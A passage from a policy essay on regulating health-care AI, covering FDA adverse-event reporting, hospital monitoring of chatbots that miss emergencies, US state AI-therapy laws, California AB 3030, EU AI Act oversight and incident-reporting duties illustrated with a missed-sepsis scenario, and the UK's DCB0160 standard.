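In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI itself. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Counting every report would therefore overstate the number of AI failures, but counting only the clear cases could miss many.

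In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports on devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products, and many lacked basic details, such as where the event happened. The reporting form's categories of malfunction, injury and death also fit AI poorly, because a model can become less accurate when used on a different group of patients without any apparent malfunction.

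A missed escalation is especially unlikely to reach the database. eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit* states that Part 803 requires a hospital to report only what it reasonably knows. A hospital that treats a heart attack may not know that the patient consulted a chatbot first, since the patient may not mention it or may have died. Even if the doctors know, they may see the heart attack as the natural result of the patient's disease. The chatbot's log also contains no alert that would prompt someone to investigate.

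Suppose chatbots miss 100 heart attacks in a year, half of them at doctors' offices that report nothing. If hospital staff connect the chatbot with the harm in one in five of the other 50 cases, they will report ten. With different assumptions, ten reports could come from 20 misses or 2,000, so the number of reports can't be used to estimate how often chatbots fail.

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on sale in the United States used generative AI in a regulated way. A lack of reports about generative AI chatbots is therefore not evidence that they are safe.

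### Monitoring by hospitals themselves

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. They ask health organisations to test AI tools locally, monitor them after launch according to their risk, and tell the vendor about problems. They also encourage confidential reporting of safety events, for example to patient safety organisations, which collect these reports so that hospitals can learn from each other. The guidance is voluntary and was not a condition of accreditation when published.

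Confidential reporting could uncover near misses that a user facility does not have to report under Part 803. If Leon had reached hospital in time, the clinic could still describe what the assistant did and warn others. Staff may also be more willing to report a mistake if it won't become public. However, patients and outside researchers learn less from confidential reports. A confidential report also does not replace one that federal rules require.

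To monitor missed escalations, a hospital has to review conversations that raised no alert, because it can't rely on staff to report them. Poursoltan and colleagues propose that hospitals using patient-facing chatbots ask whether the triggers for escalation reliably identify the conversations that need a clinician, and whether reviewing conversations afterwards is enough to find and deal with failures. If either answer is no, the hospital can change the triggers, limit the subjects the chatbot may discuss, or add more human oversight.

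Poursoltan and colleagues also caution that routine hospital data may not be enough to support regulatory or other high-stakes claims about reliability, which may need standardised measurements and independent judges. This matters because hospitals often rely on vendors' software to record what went wrong. For Leon's assistant, a clinician who doesn't work for the vendor could read a random sample of conversations and compare them with later emergency admissions.

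### The 2025 advisory committee and what followed

The FDA has been considering how to regulate generative AI in mental health. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. Its first meeting on generative AI devices in general was a year earlier, according to a MedTech Dive report. The committee's advice does not bind the agency.

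The FDA based the 2025 discussion on a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression. It then asked about a version sold without a prescription and one that diagnoses users itself. Both versions remove a clinician who might have known that the patient was at risk. Someone who buys the chatbot directly might have no doctor to receive an alert, so the manufacturer would have to provide another route to human help or accept that its product can only make referrals.

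In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI. FDA (2026) invited comments until 19 October on how to assess these devices before release and monitor them afterwards. The paper is not guidance and creates no new duties.

According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper considers risk in terms of how much the device does by itself, from giving information to acting without supervision, and how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong answer. It also raises the questions of how to weigh under-escalation against over-escalation in devices that direct patients to care, and whether advice to patients is inherently riskier than advice to clinicians. Advice to patients often will be riskier, because they know less and so are less likely to spot a mistake, and usually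 nobody else checks the reply.

Another question is whether a "talk to your doctor" notice makes a chatbot's advice less of an instruction. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering how a conversation can move from giving general information to telling a patient what to do. A notice at the start would do little to help someone who asks 20 messages later whether his chest pain can wait until Thursday and is reassured.

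The FDA is exploring tests modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first have to show clinical knowledge and safe behaviour on benchmarks. The company would then have to confirm that the device works in realistic conditions, perhaps by running it silently or having clinicians judge its answers, with a clinical trial where the risk justifies one. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* adds that the tests might examine whether a device recognises urgent situations. They should also examine what happens next, since a chatbot can recognise an emergency and still send the alert to a queue nobody monitors.

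The most consequential proposal is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. There is a reasonable case for this, because no test before release can cover every conversation, and the underlying model may change. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that companies may need to monitor that model as well as their own product. But the present reporting system is too weak to make up for less evidence before release. If the FDA accepts less evidence, it should require companies to measure missed escalations in a random sample of conversations rather than wait for hospitals to send reports.

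Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. The FDA has yet to issue formal guidance. The director of its digital health centre has said to expect both a general document and narrower ones on difficult topics, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In 2026 the agency gave two generative AI tools a "breakthrough" designation, which offers help with development and review but isn't approval. Both tools draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, so the designations don't show how the FDA would treat a chatbot that talks to patients without a clinician involved.

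### State laws on AI therapy

States license health professionals, and some have used that power to decide what AI may do in therapy. The laws that Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed in 2025 give licensed professionals quite different roles.

Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they remain responsible for it. The AI can't hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions, and a professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

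Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI that they say can provide professional mental health care. Therapists there may use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling and notes, but must review the results. They can't use it to treat patients directly.

Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to tell users that they aren't human, and it limits advertising and the sharing of users' data. A company gains some legal protection if it files a policy with the state and follows it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot, and how the company responds to users at risk of harm. No therapist has to read the conversations as they happen. These rules are separate from the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals.

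Illinois gives the strongest guarantee that a licensed person makes the decisions in therapy, but its law may rule out some useful arrangements. An AI coach like Grow Therapy's, which talks to clients between sessions and alerts their therapist in a crisis, would be hard to offer there. Illinois also bars therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. A literal reading could stop a therapist from using software that flags suicidal thoughts, although lawmakers probably didn't intend that. An exception for safety alerts that go to a clinician would solve the problem.

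None of these laws requires a licensed person to take part in an ordinary conversation with a general chatbot. A user in Chicago who can no longer buy an AI therapist can still tell a companion app the same things, and the company may avoid the Illinois law by not presenting the app as therapy. The state then depends on rules for companion chatbots, which mostly require referrals. Utah's approach at least gives companies a reason to involve therapists in designing a product that people will use for support anyway. No good evidence yet shows which approach is safer.

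### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay on screen throughout. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

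The law also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed. The reasoning is sensible, because a reviewed draft is closer to an ordinary message from a clinician, and a permanent AI label could make patients distrust sound advice. But the exemption removes both the label and the instructions for reaching a human, so a patient who receives a reviewed message may know less about where to turn if it seems wrong.

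AB 3030 doesn't specify how careful a review must be. Maya's 18 seconds per message could qualify for the exemption just as three minutes would, so a clinic that wants to drop the notice has a financial reason to choose the faster review. In Biro's experiment, doctors missed two thirds of the planted errors in drafted replies, which suggests that the review replacing the notice might give patients little protection.

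The incentive may be weak, because a clinic can add a notice automatically at almost no cost, and many will want a clinician to check messages for other reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits. No study appears to have measured whether the exemption has changed how clinics review drafts. Researchers could compare review times and error rates at clinics that display the notice with those at clinics that rely on the exemption.

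A live chatbot will rarely qualify for California's exemption from the notice requirement, because its replies reach the patient before anyone has read them. Alan Health's doctors in France check each reply within 15 minutes, which would probably be too late to qualify in California. The law therefore rightly requires the notice for the products with the least human review.

California could reduce the incentive for nominal review without making clinics label every message. It could require every message to include instructions for reaching a human, regardless of who reviewed it. It could also limit the labeling exemption to clinics that test their reviewers with planted errors and record how many they catch. A clinic whose reviewers catch too few of the errors, such as one in three, could still send the messages but would have to tell patients that AI wrote them.

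## European Union and United Kingdom rules for health uses

From December 2027 at the earliest, EU hospitals that use a high-risk AI system will have to assign competent people to oversee it. The duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and won't cover most of the chatbots that people confide in. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. It relies on its medical device regulator and, in England, on a safety standard for the health service.

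### Which health products are high-risk

A health product can be high-risk under the AI Act on two grounds. The first is that the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The second is that its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding which emergency calls get help first. A triage assistant in an emergency department can qualify on both grounds, because EU device law requires an outside assessment of most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

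Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no formal clinical assessment, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is and directs the response could also be high-risk. The draft excludes tools that manage appointments, identify patients or transcribe emergency calls from the high-risk category. It isn't binding and, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), has no formal timetable for adoption.

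Having a clinician check an AI system's output doesn't keep the system out of the EU's high-risk category. Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that classification depends on what a system is for, which human involvement doesn't change. The US, by contrast, can exempt decision support because a clinician is able to review it. The European rule is more consistent with the experiments on reviewers.

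Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Most general and companion chatbots therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even if many of their users are ill or suicidal.

| Product | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Assistant that ranks emergency patients by urgency | High-risk on both grounds |
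| Symptom checker that tells people at home whether they need a doctor | High-risk as a medical device |
| Chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis and directs the response | Could be high-risk |
| Stress-management app with no medical purpose | Not high-risk |
| Companion chatbot | Not high-risk |
| Pharmacy bot for refills and opening hours | Not high-risk |

A health service can also make a product high-risk by the way it uses it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose becomes the tool's provider. A clinic that set up a general chatbot to sort emergency patients would then have to supply the technical documentation and risk management that the law normally requires of a software company, which few clinics could do for a model they didn't build.

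### What ordinary chatbots owe

The main requirement for a chatbot outside the high-risk category is transparency. Under Article 50, it must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article has applied since August 2026, and the Commission has drafted guidelines on it, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). Article 50 doesn't require the chatbot to detect a crisis or show a helpline number, so the EU requires less of companion chatbots in this respect than California does.

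The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, in force since February 2025. A companion app that deliberately exploited a lonely user's distress to keep her paying might break them. The page also lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses. The Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, so the category could include a coaching app that infers sadness from a user's voice, but not one that infers it from typed words.

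Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. If a chatbot built on such a model contributed to a death, the model's developer might have to report it even though the chatbot isn't high-risk. The AI Office would learn of the failure, but the report wouldn't put a person in touch with the next user in danger.

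### What the system must let its overseer do

Article 14 places duties on the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable the overseer to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
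- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build them into the software or tell the deployer what to put in place.

A stop button helps only if work can continue without the system. An emergency department that switches off its triage assistant needs a procedure for sorting patients manually and nurses who still know how to do it. The provider can supply the button, but the hospital has to keep its nurses in practice.

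Article 14 gives an overseer some of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. Being able to override the system gives her causal power, and understanding it contributes to epistemic access. But she could have both and still fail because she is exhausted or because her employer rewards speed. The article mentions automation bias but sets no limit on how often reviewers may show it. Its only numerical requirement, that at least two people separately confirm a match by remote biometric identification, has some exceptions for the police and does not cover triage.

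### What the hospital must do

Article 26 covers deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers patients, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

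"Support" may be the most useful word in Article 26 because it could include time. If Maya's drafting tool counted as high-risk, her clinic would struggle to argue that 18 seconds was adequate support for checking each reply. The Act gives no figure, so a regulator or court would have to decide how much time is enough.

The hospital must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for health care, because a patient who suffers lasting harm may not complain for a year, and by then the hospital could lawfully have deleted the only record of what the assistant advised. Hospitals would be wise to keep the logs for as long as the patient's medical record, where privacy law allows it.

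### What happens after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. The plan is very important for finding missed emergencies, because they trigger no alert. A good plan for a triage assistant would have hospitals compare the assistant's ratings with patients' final diagnoses, including for patients it rated as able to wait.

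The Commission was originally going to set a binding template for these plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This lets companies fit the plan to their own organisation, but also makes it easier for them to choose measures that never reveal a missed case.

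Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the deadlines. The provider must report as soon as it has established that a link between the system and the harm is at least reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it can't alter the system in a way that might hide the cause before telling the authorities.

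The statutory time limits can also run from the day the deployer learns of the incident, so a hospital that takes a week to tell the provider may use up about half of the provider's 15 days. Deployers should inform the provider within 24 hours, according to the Commission's interpretation of "immediately" in draft guidance from September 2025 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026.

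### The dates after the 2026 changes

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including Articles 50, 72 and 73 |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on combining the Act with product laws, such as those on medical devices |
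| 2 September 2027 | Guidance on monitoring after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The omnibus did not change the general application date, as a Future of Privacy Forum timeline shows (FPF, 2026). Articles 72 and 73 have therefore formally applied since August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates. A provider therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

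An emergency triage assistant that is also a medical device falls under both of the later dates. Under the omnibus, such a product follows the assessment procedure for devices, but it isn't clear which date applies. A cautious provider would prepare for December 2027.

Products already on the market get much longer to comply. The Act will apply to an older high-risk system only once its design changes significantly, unless public authorities are its intended users. A private hospital could keep using an unchanged triage tool from 2027 without ever having to meet the duties in Article 26. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that work, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements that would subject those products to the whole Act. Tools built on language models may lose the exemption sooner, since their makers change them often.

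### How device law prevents double reporting

Manufacturers of medical devices already have to report serious incidents under the vigilance rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act applies in addition to these rules. The MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, states in its guidance that the two laws apply simultaneously and complement each other.

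Article 73 limits AI Act reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, so that companies do not have to report the same injury twice. They report harm to a patient's health only to the device authority.

Patients lose little by this because the vigilance rules also cover incidents that might have led to death or a serious decline in health, while the AI Act's definition covers only harm that happened. If a nurse notices at the last moment that the assistant has sent a dying patient to the waiting room, the manufacturer may have to report the near miss under device law, but it would go unreported if the triage tool weren't a device.

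The vigilance rules require manufacturers to report incidents but require member states only to encourage reports from health professionals and patients, which makes hospitals the weak point. Some countries, including Germany, require health professionals to report under national law. Article 26 of the AI Act will help because it obliges every deployer of a high-risk system to tell the provider about a serious incident.

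That improvement may not last. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) called for moving medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. Most of the Act, including Articles 14, 26, 72 and 73, doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. The July 2026 omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

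If lawmakers adopt the plan to move devices to Section B, a hospital using a diagnostic chatbot would no longer have a duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent overseer. The duty would probably remain for emergency triage, which Annex III lists separately. Manufacturers have a fair complaint about satisfying two sets of rules for one product, but the move would also remove duties on hospitals. Device law doesn't replace those duties because it mostly regulates manufacturers.

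The omnibus already allows a smaller reduction. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law gives equal protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements need not also apply. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26.

### A missed sepsis, day by day

Suppose an emergency department uses an assistant that rates how urgently each patient needs care, using the patient's answers and first measurements. It is a medical device that went on sale in September 2028, so both laws apply in full. On Monday 2 October 2028, Elena, who is 67, arrives with a fever, confusion and low blood pressure. These are signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The assistant rates her as able to wait, and the triage nurse accepts the rating. Four hours later Elena collapses. She survives with permanent kidney damage. On Wednesday 4 October, a doctor reviewing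 her case sees that the assistant rated her urgency far too low.

| Event | Who reports | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital identifies the incident on 4 October | Hospital | Software firm | 5 October, under the draft guidance |
| The firm learns of an unanticipated serious decline in a patient's health on 5 October | Firm | Device authority | 15 October |
| The firm also sees on 5 October that the fault is a serious threat to public health | Firm | Device authority | 7 October |
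| The firm finds on 20 October that the assistant unlawfully discriminates against some patients | Firm | Authority the country has chosen for AI Act reports on devices | 4 November |

The duty to report applies even though the nurse accepted the rating. Both laws cover harm that a system causes indirectly, and a triage assistant is most likely to cause such harm by misleading a clinician.

The firm might argue for a later date in the second row. Device law normally allows 15 days to report, but shortens this to ten for a death or an *unanticipated* serious decline in health. If the firm's risk analysis had predicted that the assistant would miss some cases of sepsis, the firm could claim that this decline was anticipated and report on 20 October. An authority should be reluctant to accept that argument, because doing so would reward the firm for having known about the danger.

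The firm reports under Article 73 of the AI Act only in the fourth row. If its investigation showed that the assistant gives lower ratings to patients who don't speak the local language well, the firm would report Elena's injury and the discrimination separately, to different authorities or to different departments of the same one.

If the assistant weren't a device, Article 73 would cover the injury itself. The firm would have until 19 October to report it, because the 15 days could run from the hospital's discovery on 4 October. If Elena had died, the firm would have until 14 October. The firm couldn't easily defend itself by saying the software ran normally, since Hunton (2025) reports that the draft guidance treats a misclassification as a possible incident or malfunction.

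As in Leon's case, the hospital should phone the firm at once instead of waiting for these dates. It should also stop using the ratings for patients with signs of infection. The firm should save an exact copy of the software before correcting it. If it changes the product to remove the danger, device law also requires it to warn the other hospitals without delay.

This depends on the doctor who reviewed the case on Wednesday, because staff could easily have blamed the infection without looking at the rating. A hospital can reduce this risk by checking the first rating of every patient who later turns out to have sepsis, including those who recovered.

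### The United Kingdom

A hospital in England that introduced Elena's assistant would first have to follow DCB0160, a mandatory standard for health organisations that put digital systems into use. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to the companies that make the systems. Both cover ordinary software as well as AI, so a hospital can't avoid DCB0160 by arguing that a product isn't high-risk.

DCB0160 requires the hospital to name a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk. The hospital then records each way the system could hurt patients in a hazard log, along with its causes, the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the measures to prevent it. The safety officer must approve a written case that the system is safe enough before staff begin using it. Afterwards, the hospital must keep the log up to date and reconsider the risks when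 the system changes.

One hazard in the log for a triage assistant would be "rates a patient with sepsis as able to wait". The causes might include a confused patient giving wrong answers. As a control, the nurse could measure blood pressure and breathing rate and calculate a standard early-warning score before seeing the AI's rating. A high score would automatically override a low urgency rating. The log should also name the person responsible for checking that nurses do this, including on night shifts.

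DCB0160 is stronger than Article 26 in one way, because a named clinician must use her professional judgement to endorse the decision to go ahead. It also requires the hospital to consider a specific failure before anyone gets hurt. But DCB0160 leaves the hospital to judge whether a control works. The hospital can list "nurse reviews the rating" as a control in its log and lower the estimated risk accordingly, without any evidence of how often nurses catch a bad rating. The standard also applies to health and care organisations, so it doesn't cover a companion app that someone downloads at home.

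If the assistant still hurts a patient, the manufacturer has to tell the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices. Rules in force in Great Britain since June 2025 shortened the usual reporting deadline for serious incidents from 30 days to 15. As in the EU, the deadline is ten days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health and two days for a serious threat to public health. Staff and patients can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. In a British hospital, the firm would have had about as long to report Elena's injury as under EU rules, but no separate AI law would have required it to report discrimination.

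Northern Ireland still follows EU device law, so changes to that law affect it too. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes the Commission's December 2025 proposal on devices, which followed an evaluation, begun in 2024, of the existing law.

The UK is also reconsidering its rules. In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, companies and regulators test how to assess AI devices that fit the present rules badly. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission on regulating AI in health care, with recommendations due in 2026. The government has long planned to move more medical software out of the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare that their own products meet the rules. This would improve the regulation of patient-facing chatbots, because an outside assessor could ask for evidence that emergencies reach a human.

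### Who decides what competence means

Victoria McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the AI Act requires a person with the competence, training and authority to oversee a system, but that nobody says exactly how to provide one or enforce the duty. She adds that companies often give the job to an existing member of staff. She also cites a report that several contractors whom OpenAI paid to grade its model's answers lost their jobs for using AI to do it. A company could similarly employ a trained overseer who leaves the oversight to another AI system.

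A deployer that breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But each member state decides whether and how much to fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face a much smaller penalty than a private one, or none. Inspectors can easily check whether a hospital has appointed someone to oversee an AI system, but proving that this person isn't competent is much harder.

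The criticism about competence is right so far. High-risk systems must have competent overseers, but nobody has yet said what level of competence would satisfy that requirement. Lawmakers have even relaxed a related duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support that understanding, and the article states that they needn't guarantee any particular level.

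Defenders of the Act reply that a law covering everything from exam marking to surgery can't contain a test for triage nurses, and that standards and guidance will fill in the detail. This is a reasonable approach. European standards bodies are preparing the standards, and providers that follow them will be presumed to comply. But Data Protection Report found in May 2026 that only three were available as drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, and that most of the rest were still in preparation. Lawmakers in effect conceded some of McClune's point when they postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late.

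The standards may also help providers more than hospitals, because they mainly show a provider how to build a system that someone can oversee. The hospital, as the deployer, has to find a competent person to oversee it, and will depend on guidelines from the Commission for that. The omnibus added the deployer's duties to the subjects these guidelines must cover, but it set no date for that part.

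Even good guidance could fall short if it describes competence only as courses and qualifications, because wrong advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in Qazi's trials. The AI Act requires the provider to state how accurate the assistant is, but neither the Act nor DCB0160 requires anyone to measure how often the nurses catch the assistant's mistakes.

*Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) suggests making oversight proportionate to the harm a patient could suffer, and enforcing it through medical device certification. Certification would be a good place to require a catch rate, the share of the software's errors that clinicians notice. The provider could measure it by planting errors in cases that clinicians review at the pace of a real department, and publish the result alongside the software's accuracy. Each hospital could then run a smaller version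 of the test with its own staff.

The objection to a planted-error test is that it would add to the cost of compliance. Bignami and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €29,277 a year for each AI system, plus €16,800–23,000 for certification, and they worry that this favours large companies. Those estimates predate the 2026 changes, but small firms do have less money for paperwork. However, the test would be one of the few requirements that directly measure whether the overseer protects patients, so a regulator that wants to reduce the burden should look for savings in other requirements first.
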